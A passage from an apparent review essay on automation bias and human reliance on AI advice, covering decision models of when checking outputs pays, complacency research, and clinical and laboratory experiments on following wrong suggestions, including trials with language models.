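Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate d from hospital data, using one clinician's diagnoses of 38 patients. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 cases with the AI. The AI alone did so in 14 cases. The paper's formula implies that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, which would mean that most checks aren't worth making. But the estimate depends on a difference of one case between the AI alone and the clinician using it, and Huang and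 colleagues present it as a demonstration, not a test of the model.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) reaches a related result for advice that arrives before the user has gathered her own information. Such advice can change her search so much that her final decision gets worse, even though she has chosen the best balance of accuracy and effort for herself. If she is a doctor, her patient would bear the worse decision without benefiting from the effort she saved.

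In practice people also decide how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint by an independent researcher, assumes that the chance of still having missed an error shrinks exponentially with checking time. In his example, an error takes an average of 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with later if nobody catches it. Checking then saves time on average only if the system's error rate is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that threshold, a worker who checks for the best length of time lets errors through at exactly the threshold rate. A better system therefore saves her time but does not make the finished work more accurate until it is good enough to leave unchecked.

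Opacity would lengthen the time needed to find an error. For a system with a 5% error rate, Lijo's formula gives these results:

| Average time to find an error | Best checking time | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 9 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 1.7% |
| 25 minutes | 4 minutes | 4.2% |
| 30 minutes | none | 5% |

In this model, a sensible user spends longer checking a system that is mildly opaque but gives up checking one that is severely opaque. An experiment that compared one legible system with one opaque system could therefore find more checking, less checking or no difference, and any of these results would fit the model. Counting the errors that users miss would be a better test, because the model predicts that these rise steadily with opacity.

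A user who rarely checks a system's output may be acting reasonably. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) treats trust as checking a partner less often. In its simulations of repeated games, players who did this could do better than players who checked every move, provided that checking reduced payoffs enough. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) reports that this kind of trust also helps cooperation when players make occasional mistakes. The comparison with software is limited because a mammogram classifier, unlike a player, has no motive to cheat when nobody is checking.

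### Attention and uneventful use

The inequality describes a user who decides whether to check. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) instead explains reduced checking through attention, which can drift without any decision. The paper reviews experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately, and concludes that the two overlap. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Users then look less at the information behind the automated task, which can lead to omission and commission errors.

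In their model, reduced monitoring reinforces itself. A reliable system seldom fails, so a user who monitors it less usually suffers no harm, and each uneventful period makes it easier to monitor less in the next. Noticing a failure should interrupt this loop, but the less she monitors, the fewer failures she notices.

The loop depends on a reliable system and competing work. It can occur without opacity, but opacity could speed it up by hiding failures. With the numbers from the first table, both systems make the same number of errors, but a user who checked every case would find an error in 4% of the legible system's outputs and 1% of the opaque system's. The chance of finding no errors in 100 cases is about 2% for the legible system (0.96^100) and 37% for the opaque one (0.99^100).

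Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. These findings are awkward for the view that users merely weigh the effort of checking against the risk of error, since instructions ought to change what users believe about the risk. Giving people more work does not easily separate this account from one based on lapses of attention, because a busy person's time is also worth more, which raises c. Checks that take almost no effort are more informative. Skitka's students missed events that a look at their gauges would have revealed, which lapses of attention explain more easily than the effort of a glance. The attentional account would lose support if people overlooked as many failures when the automated task was their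 only task.

### Why explanations can fail

When an opaque system takes a lot of effort to check, a person or the system itself can try to explain it. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* that this can fail even when both sides cooperate. They model explanation as a search for a concept both sides understand, from which the explainer can build up to the new idea. The explainer knows N concepts, and the listener already understands K of them. Neither knows which concepts they share, so the explainer tries them one at a time, which takes N ÷ (K + 1) attempts on average. An explainer with 300 concepts needs about 27 attempts on average if the listener shares 10 of them, and 100 if the listener shares only 2.

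Each attempt takes time, and each failure suggests that the two have less in common than they hoped. Suppose the listener considers every amount of overlap equally likely. She should give the first attempt an even chance of success and, if it fails, give the next about one chance in three. If the time an attempt takes is worth 40% as much as a successful explanation, she should stop after one failed attempt, even though the two may share a concept they haven't found.

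Both parties in the model are honest, communicate perfectly and want the explanation to succeed. Truong and colleagues give the example of an engineer explaining to a doctor how a random forest works, which is a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The doctor knows about second opinions, which would be a good place to start, but the engineer begins with the mathematics and they run out of time. If the concepts the two parties share stay the same, a more knowledgeable explainer has a harder task because they have more concepts to search through.

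The title is stronger than the model justifies. The explainer in the model has to pick concepts blindly, which is not ideal, although Truong and colleagues call their assumptions ideal because the explainer can move freely from any concept to any other. An engineer who has taught fifty doctors knows where to begin, and might succeed in two or three attempts instead of 27. The result would not apply in practice if experienced explainers nearly always succeeded in the time users have.

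Truong and colleagues think that users who cannot get an explanation must either reject the output or trust the system. They consider trust inferior to understanding, because a person who accepts a result without understanding it cannot adapt it to a new case. Their account leaves out users who can check the output themselves. For users who cannot, they recommend independent tests of the system's record, much as Durán and Formanek do.

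### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

Even a user who never checks a system's outputs could use it well if she could sense which ones to doubt. The hypothetical user B could not, and would have done best by accepting every output. Accepting every output can be the best policy even for a user who treats her own disagreement as evidence against the system. Suppose she answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the system answers 90% correctly, and she cannot tell from a particular output whether it is right. If their mistakes are independent, the system is right in 69% of their disagreements, so she should still follow it every time.

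To benefit from overruling the system, a user needs a sign that an output is more likely to be wrong than right. If the system is 90% accurate, right outputs outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so the sign has to be more than nine times as common among wrong outputs as among right ones. At 95% accuracy, it has to be more than 19 times as common. It is therefore hard to find good reasons to overrule an accurate system, even a fairly transparent one.

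The system's explanations might look odd for 60 of its 100 wrong answers and 45 of its 900 right ones. By overruling all 105, the user would raise her score from 900 to 915. If the explanations looked odd for 90 of the right answers instead, overruling all the suspicious answers would lower her score to 870. The odd look would still be a useful reason to check, because 60 of the 150 suspicious answers would be wrong (q = 0.4). Even with the opaque system's values, the expected benefit of a check would be 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 8, which exceeds its cost of 5.

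*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves a limit on how much showing a system's confidence can help users decide when to rely on it for yes-or-no questions. The proof assumes that the person and the system are both calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Any rule for combining their answers that is guaranteed to do no worse than the less accurate of the two must essentially always follow the same one, except when the other is completely certain. This is because two separate confidence levels do not reveal when the person is right and the system wrong. However, the guarantee has to hold for every possible pattern of errors. A hospital that has recorded how its radiologists and its software err on the same scans can do better, and it can keep that record without seeing inside the software.

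Researchers can also misread the harm that opacity does here. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) divides a user's losses into those from relying too much or too little overall and those from failing to tell good advice from bad. It measures the second kind by comparing the user with a rational person who relies on the AI equally often. If the available information contains no sign of error, the rational person cannot tell good advice from bad either, so the user's measured loss of this kind is close to zero. Researchers can detect the harm only by comparing the best score possible with the opaque system to the best score possible with a legible one.

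The argument for uniform acceptance depends on the assumptions that the system is more accurate than the user, that she has no relevant knowledge of the case, and that all errors are equally bad. If a missed tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm, she should overrule a "benign" output whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 in 11. If the gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice were as wide with an opaque system as with a legible one, opacity could not be hiding any signs they use to tell right advice from wrong.

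### Learning how good the system is

A user who accepts everything needs to know if the system gets worse. Suppose its accuracy has been 95% and may have dropped to 90%. She wants no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real drop. The standard formula for the number of scored cases, meaning cases in which she learns whether the output was right, is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 149

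The figures 1.645 and 0.842 express the two risks she accepts, and the square roots measure how much her tally would vary by chance. So she needs roughly 150 scored cases. If she handles 20 cases a day and learns the truth about all of them, she has enough in eight working days. If she learns the truth about one a day, she needs about seven months, and by then the vendor may have replaced the system.

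She takes longer to detect the drop in accuracy if her checks miss some errors. If a check exposes 80% of errors, the share of checked cases in which she finds an error rises from 4% to 8%, and she needs about 190 checked cases to detect the drop. If a check exposes 20%, the share rises from 1% to 2%, and she needs about 790.

A user who never checks the system's output sees only the errors that come to light on their own. Opacity can trap her in this position, because checking isn't worth the effort at the error rate she believes in, and without checking she doesn't discover that it has risen. This situation comes closest to the claim that opacity turns trust into dependency, since she would respond to evidence but never receives any.

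But the inequality includes only the value of a check for the case at hand. A check also provides information for later cases, so a far-sighted user would check a sample even if no single check was worth the effort for its own case. Lijo calculates that his worker would need to check 352 drafts without finding an error before she could be 95% confident that the system was good enough to leave unchecked. That is a lot for one person, but colleagues can share their results, and thirty radiologists who each score five cases have 150 between them.

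Unchecked reliance can also spread between colleagues. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulates 400 people who repeatedly do a task alone, accept an AI answer or check it. They learn the truth about the AI when they check, while unchecked use gives them a weaker and overly favourable impression. With a poor system and hard tasks, an index of unchecked reliance on imperfect answers was about 0.30, whether or not people shared their experiences. It rose to about 0.51 when they could also see colleagues accepting answers unchecked and came to see this as normal. The simulation assumes that unchecked use creates a favourable bias, so it shows what would follow from that bias but is not evidence that people have it.

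Poor feedback can keep users relying too little on a machine as well as too much. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a doctor learns whether a machine was right only when she acts, for instance by taking a biopsy. Even a rational doctor may never find out how good the machine is, and may go on distrusting and overruling it indefinitely.

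The calculation assumes that checked cases resemble the rest and that errors do not come in clusters. If users who saw no scored cases still reduced their reliance soon after a hidden drop in accuracy, they must have been learning from something the model leaves out.

### Advice that nobody can score

Some advice can never be fully checked against outcomes. A manager who hires the recommended candidate, for example, does not find out how the other would have done. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a way to judge such advice when it comes from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. They define warrant as the range of circumstances over which a recommendation has support, and they estimate it by changing the question and checking whether the answer changes.

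Their procedure repeats the question ten times, rewords it or swaps the order of the options, narrows it (from managers to HR managers, say), and then broadens or shifts it (to all employees, or to HR employees). The recommendation falls into one of four categories:

- *No warrant*: it changes when the question is repeated or reworded.
- *Conditional warrant*: it survives those tests but changes in a narrower case.
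- *Basic warrant*: it holds in the narrower cases but changes in a broader or related one.
- *Strong warrant*: it survives every test.

Vardi and Sedoc asked seven language models 100 questions, each with two possible answers. Depending on the model, between 25 and 81 of the recommendations had no warrant. The models' stated confidence did not reliably indicate which recommendations were warranted. Two models reported 100% confidence when asked whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but both failed the repetition and rewording tests.

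Vardi and Sedoc had no correct answers to compare with, so they checked whether people agreed more on questions where the recommendation had more warrant. People did for six of the models, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59, but the correlation for the seventh was weak and not significant. On 40 further questions that experts had sorted in advance, the procedure chose the experts' category in 30% to 60% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 25% expected by chance.

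These tests give a user some evidence about an individual output without opening the system, and they take about 30 queries, which software can run for her. They cannot verify the output, however, because all the evidence comes from language models. A system that gave the same bad recommendation every time would receive strong warrant, and people may agree with the recommendation because they share the system's prejudice. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that the procedure tries only some of the possible variations, and that gaps in its coverage can only make a recommendation look better supported than it is. The tests are most useful for exposing poorly supported advice.

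### Losing the alternative

Better evidence about a system helps a user only if she has a good alternative to it. Suppose she gets 85% of cases right unaided. She should follow a system that gets 90% right and drop it if it falls to 75%. Now suppose that after some years of using the system, her unaided accuracy has fallen to 70%. If the system then degrades to 75%, she should still follow it, because it is more accurate than she is. So she keeps following it even if she knows exactly how bad it has become. In 1,000 cases she makes about 250 errors, when she would once have made about 150 working alone.

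Disuse causes this form of dependency. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, defines deskilling as the withering of a skill through sustained disuse, and notes that each act of delegation along the way may be reasonable. As a remedy, it suggests bringing back the practice that the system displaced. A doctor who never does the work herself can lose her skill this way even if she could inspect every step the system takes.

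Opacity contributes to dependence only by discouraging practice. A user who checks a legible system works through part of the case herself, which maintains her skill. If opacity makes checking too much effort to be worthwhile, she loses even this practice. A hospital could compensate by having radiologists read some scans unaided every week, however opaque the software.

In the formal models of skill loss, people lose skill by putting in less effort or delegating more. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), more AI assistance shifts the long-run distribution of skill downward, because the model treats assistance and effort as perfect substitutes and makes skill depend on effort. The result would weaken if people spent the time they saved on harder cases. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) tracks a person's skill and her tendency to delegate, which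 grows when assisted work seems to go better than unaided work. Of two people who start out almost alike, one can stay skilled while the other does not. A more capable AI can make skill loss more likely, because delegation looks beneficial for longer while skill decays.

The example depends on an invented fall in the user's unaided accuracy, from 85% to 70%. Surveys that find weaker critical thinking among heavy users of AI cannot confirm such a fall, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cautions, because they compare different people at one moment. Measuring the same people's unaided work over time could confirm or refute it. The example also leaves out alternatives such as a colleague who still gets 85% right or a rival product that gets 80%, either of which would give the user a choice again. If users of an open system and users of a closed one lost the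 same amount of skill after equal use, disuse alone would explain the loss.

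## Laboratory and clinical experiments on following wrong advice

In the formal models, the harm from a wrong output depends on whether the user checks it and whether she ever learns that it was wrong. Experimenters can observe both. They usually pick cases with known answers, give people wrong advice on some of them, and compare the errors on those cases with those people make unaided. If readers miss 20 of 100 fractures on their own and 35 when software labels the same bones normal, the wrong advice accounts for 15 missed fractures.

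The size of the effect is hard to judge without knowing how people perform unaided. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, every image came with a suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists scored about 80% with correct suggestions and 20% with wrong ones, but this gap includes the help they got from correct suggestions. If they would have scored 65% unaided, for example, the wrong suggestions lowered their score by 45 points and the correct ones raised it by 15. The 12 images with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the others. The harm was probably still large, since radiologists would be unlikely to score anywhere near 20% on their own.

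If an experiment lasts one session, the system's quality never changes, and users get no feedback, researchers also cannot observe whether users would adjust their reliance when given reason to. They need that second observation to distinguish dependency from trust that is mistaken but responsive to evidence.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested professional pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. Like Skitka's non-pilot students, who missed events that their own gauges showed, the pilots made omission and commission errors. When they described their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember confirming signs that the simulator had not displayed. Users' reports that they checked the machine are therefore weak evidence that they did.

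Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, studied how the consistency of a system's reliability affects how well people monitor it. Over four half-hour sessions, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for faults. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of the faults, either high or low. For others, it alternated between the high and low rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant system were much worse at noticing the faults it missed than people with an alternating one. When monitoring was the only task, people were very good at noticing these faults, whether or not the system's reliability varied. This fits the attentional explanation, which holds that complacency occurs only when other tasks compete for attention.

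*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares military cadets with civilians, cites a later summary of such findings by Lyell and Coiera and infers that more accurate algorithms cause more automation bias. But the original comparison was between systems with constant and varying reliability, and one of the constant systems was poor. A safer conclusion is that people watch a system more closely when its performance visibly changes. These participants did respond to the system's performance, though they had gauges that showed what it had missed.

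In medicine, the best-known early estimate comes from Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's review *Automation bias* (2012), which found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in relative terms. If clinicians got 20 of 100 cases wrong unaided, they would get about 25 wrong with wrong advice. The review also reported that clinicians abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases, depending on the study.

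Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, noticed that automation bias also appeared when clinicians had only one task to attend to, such as a diagnosis. The cockpit research had not led them to expect this. They proposed that the work of verification could be the cause. A pilot can check a fault message by glancing at a gauge, while a doctor checking a suggested diagnosis may have to combine a history, an examination and several test results. On this account, opacity adds to automation bias only where it makes verification more complex.

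### False alarms and misses

An automated aid can err by raising a false alarm or by missing a real problem, and people adjust to the two errors differently. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students do a tracking task while monitoring a system with the help of an imperfect aid. An aid prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms changed how students responded both to alarms and to silence, whereas misses seemed to affect only their response to silence.

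One likely reason is that users find out about false alarms more often than about misses. A person who responds to a false alarm checks the equipment and sees that nothing is wrong, but she discovers a miss only if she was checking anyway or if the damage shows later. Misses are therefore less likely to correct her trust.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi and colleagues (2004) studied missed cancers in breast screening. Twenty readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with marks from detection software. The researchers included an unusually large number of cancers on which the software was wrong. Nineteen other readers judged the same images without the software and found more of the cancers. The difference was largest for cancers that the software had failed to mark. The readers with the software could see every image in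 full, so the missing marks probably made them search less or doubt what they saw.

### Experiments with clinicians

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe more fully the pathology experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues use as evidence of strong automation bias. The experts first estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images on their own. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with the output of a working AI model on the screen. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share for a common DNA test.

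The paper's 7% rate of automation bias covers all estimates made with the AI, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. It therefore understates how often experts switched to a wrong answer when the AI could have misled them. It may also overstate the AI's influence, since an expert who returns to a difficult image after two weeks may give a different estimate regardless of the AI's advice. A control group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how many of the 38 changes from right to wrong would have happened anyway. Still, the AI clearly had some influence. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. The experts' estimates were also more accurate on average with the AI.

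A primary-care simulation controlled better for doctors making the same mistake as the AI by coincidence. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In 140 consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it produced diagnoses in the background that the doctor never saw. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if the suggestion was visible, and in 19 of 47 (40%) if it was hidden.

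So a large part of the agreement with the wrong suggestions would have occurred anyway, because some cases mislead doctors and software alike. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from −3 to +37, which is compatible with no effect or with a very large one. The doctors did benefit from the assistant overall. They included a correct diagnosis among their three best guesses in an estimated 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. (One of the paper's authors works for the assistant's maker, and the doctors without the assistant could not look anything up.)

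*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports more reassuring results from a simulation. In a mock intensive-care ward, 38 physicians each treated six patients with sepsis, represented by a mannequin. They prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure, saw the doses that an AI supposedly recommended, and could then change their prescriptions. For two of the six patients, the researchers had made the recommendation dangerous by setting a dose extremely high or low. The researchers then asked the physicians whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92% also counts physicians who did not stop an unsafe dose but asked for a senior opinion.

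These physicians were far better at telling good advice from bad than the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, probably because the errors were of a different kind. An extreme dose is alarming whatever the physician knows about the system that recommended it, whereas a wrong mammogram category looks like any other. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the physicians support this explanation. When the recommendation was unsafe, they looked more often at the AI's screen but no more often at the patient's chart or monitor, so they seem to have recognised the danger from the dose and from what they already knew about the patient. The 29% is harder to interpret, because no one knows the ideal doses in sepsis and a physician may have had good reasons to reject a dose that the researchers considered safe.

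Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested a model that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations. Each of 94 radiographers and students read the X-rays from three of these examinations, first alone, then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the model, and then with the model's diagnosis and its stated confidence. The model's output generally improved accuracy, but not when the model was wrong, and not for students when the X-ray showed an injury or disease. Participants reported less trust in the model at the end than at the start, although the researchers never told them the right answers. Some participants evidently used the X-rays to judge the model. Lower reported trust does not necessarily mean less reliance, and three examinations give little time to observe a change in reliance.

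### Physicians and language models

Trials of physicians who use language models have mostly measured whether the models help. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by a white man for half of them and by a Black woman for the other half. The physicians answered four questions about the case, consulted GPT-4 after each answer and could then change it. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% in one group and from 63% to 80% in the other.

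The physicians were willing to accept good advice. Only 12% had initially chosen the right first step, which was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. But Goh and colleagues did not deliberately give them wrong advice, so the trial can't show whether they would have resisted it. Goh and colleagues also mention that later versions of ChatGPT, given the same case, sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of the emergency department. A physician who trusted the earlier answers would have had no obvious sign that the advice had changed.

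Access to good advice does not always help. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. In another trial in the review, wrong advice from a language model misled physicians who had been trained to use AI. Physicians can therefore use a language model too little or too much, and average accuracy alone does not show which they did. The review cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies.

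### Contrary results

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Several of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. The survey suggests that many of these workers had no reason to review the advice carefully. This may explain some of the findings of bias, but not those from mammography, where the participants were radiologists reading the kind of image they read at work.

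*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) describes three experiments in the Netherlands in which people received the same prediction but were told it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three. In the second experiment, which had 904 participants, people were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

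The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made the officials more alert. If so, news about other systems changed how the officials treated advice, which would be a sign of responsiveness. But the researchers had no pre-scandal group of officials for comparison, and a real difference between officials and other citizens could also explain the result.

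Their null result on automation bias shows only that people gave machine advice no more weight than human advice. They could still have given too much weight to both. Dratsch's radiologists might have made as many errors if the suggestions had come from a respected colleague.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Most of these experiments require an answer for every case, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five in which people could decline to answer. The 3,132 participants were each asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined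 6% of the time. In a replication, the shares were 44% and 3%.

The later experiments added financial incentives. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared without participants requesting it.

| | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
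|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to the AI gave fewer correct answers in total than people without it, so some of them must have given up answers they would have got right. With the payments in Study 3, the average participant would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 36 cents with it.

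Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's use of the advice cannot have been sensible delegation because the advice was wrong, but whether delegation is sensible depends on what people could know at the time. Under the payment rule, participants gained money on average by answering whenever their chance of being right exceeded one half. In Study 2, participants with the AI and money at stake gave their answers an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. If they believed this, they were right to answer. Without money at stake, participants lost nothing by guessing. Their mistake was to expect that a language model's ready answer about such details would be correct, and the experimenters had picked the questions so that this expectation would fail.

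Participants did not learn between questions whether the AI had been right, so they had little opportunity to revise their view of it. These results are therefore compatible with trust that was mistaken but would have responded to evidence. It is also unknown whether people give up the answer "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right and doing so would often be an improvement.

### Experience, time pressure, incentives and effort

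In several experiments, experience reduced the harm from wrong advice but did not eliminate it. When the suggestions in the mammogram experiment were wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8%, and very experienced ones 45.5%. Pathologists with more years of practice tended to give somewhat less weight to the AI's estimate. In the intensive-care simulation, junior physicians stopped about as many unsafe recommendations as senior ones, but they asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for the seniors. Beginners who know their limits can make up for some of their inexperience if there is someone to ask. Cusacovich and colleagues found that the less accurate doctors gained most from the assistant, but they ranked the doctors by their unaided results in the same experiment, so chance alone would produce some of this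 pattern.

Time pressure made the pathologists' errors larger but not more frequent. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown, and the experts changed a right estimate to a wrong one 19 times both with and without it. In those cases, they missed the true value by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Their reliance on the AI also rose slightly under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its number). Rosbach and colleagues cite other research with mixed results, some of which found that people rely less on automation when time is short. A countdown also poorly imitates the pressure of a long list of waiting patients. Festor and colleagues put no time pressure on their physicians, which may have helped the physicians stop so many unsafe doses.

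Incentives help to a limited extent. With money at stake, participants in Study 3 of the film experiments consulted the AI on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27. They declined to answer more often and got more answers right, but they still did worse than people without the AI. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people held accountable for accuracy made fewer automation errors. But in the 1998 experiment with pilots, telling them that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of what they were told double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful people.

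If some people change their behaviour when errors have worse consequences for them, then part of their earlier reliance was a choice about effort, as the inequality for when checking is worthwhile would predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a more direct test of effort, in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. However, the extra work was in fixing errors, and some participants may have seen that a suggestion was wrong and left it. An opaque system mainly makes errors harder to find, so an experiment that varied only the effort of finding them would be closer to the claim about opacity.

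### Whether people learn that an adviser is wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, come closest to separating dependency from responsive trust, because they varied the evidence people received. Students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. The first two experiments also had a group for whom it was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the student.

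In Experiment 1, students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and in Experiment 2 they did not. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive this feedback or not. Instead of a conversation, some of them got a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons. The table shows how often students adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth round.

| | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
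|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, conversation with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Experiment 3, conversation without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Experiment 3, hint with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Experiment 3, hint without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The figures in the first two rows are high partly because the fifth question was one on which the student was unsure. Jones and colleagues estimate that students would have switched answers about 40% of the time by chance. In Experiment 3, the fifth question was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, 48% of the students whose adviser had been wrong four times still let it talk them out of the right answer. (The difference between this and the 38% for the helpful adviser could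 be due to chance.)

Students who received feedback changed their behaviour within four conversations. Their trust started high and fell when they learned of errors. Students without feedback behaved like the user in the models who would respond to evidence but never receives any. This can count as dependency under the working definition, since they could not assess the adviser well enough to adjust, but it came from the lack of feedback rather than a fixed attitude to machines.

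The students in Experiment 2 had some evidence of how accurate the adviser was. During the first four conversations, when it disagreed with them on questions they felt sure about, they accepted 83% of its answers if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Afterwards they rated the wrong adviser as mistaken more often than the right one. Yet on the fifth question, where they knew little, they followed both about equally. They could use their knowledge to judge single answers, but those judgements did not lower their opinion of the adviser enough to protect them later. Rainey's radiographers, who could also inspect the evidence, did report less trust after a few cases, though it is unclear whether they acted on it.

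The experiments used extreme advisers, which makes learning unusually easy. On a question with two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the student can choose the opposite. Yet after feedback had revealed four errors, the students in Experiment 1 still followed it 61% of the time. A real system is more likely to become slightly worse, and feedback that reveals an always-wrong adviser in one session may take months to reveal a small decline.

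A fourth experiment compared GPT-4.5 with human advisers, with feedback throughout. Students adopted the language model's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. This does not necessarily contradict Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who kept the advice the same and changed only the label. The human advisers in the fourth experiment were other participants, and the language model's arguments may have been better than theirs.

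Every participant in these experiments could ignore the advice and answer alone, so the experiments cannot show dependency that comes from the lack of an alternative. They also provide little evidence about opacity itself. The students could not inspect GPT-4.5 whether or not they received feedback, and feedback was enough to make their reliance responsive. Opacity alone therefore does not turn trust into dependency. It could still do so when feedback is missing, if seeing how a system works would have given users another way to judge it. To test this, researchers would have to withhold feedback from everyone and vary how much of the system people can see.

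## Experiments that make the system less opaque

If opacity causes dependency, people who see more of a system should become better at telling its right advice from its wrong advice. Researchers have tested this by giving some participants more information about a system than others. The information has differed between experiments:

- *Workings*: the formula or rule behind every output.
- *Reasons for one output*: for example, the words that led a program to classify a review as negative.
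- *Confidence*: the program's estimate of the chance that an output is right.
- *Known errors*: how often the system fails, or on which cases.
- *Checkable evidence*: something the user can compare with the case in front of her, such as a route drawn through a maze.

A user can learn a lot from a formula or a list of reasons and still not know whether a particular output is right. An experiment can therefore make a system less opaque in the ordinary sense without making its errors easier to find.

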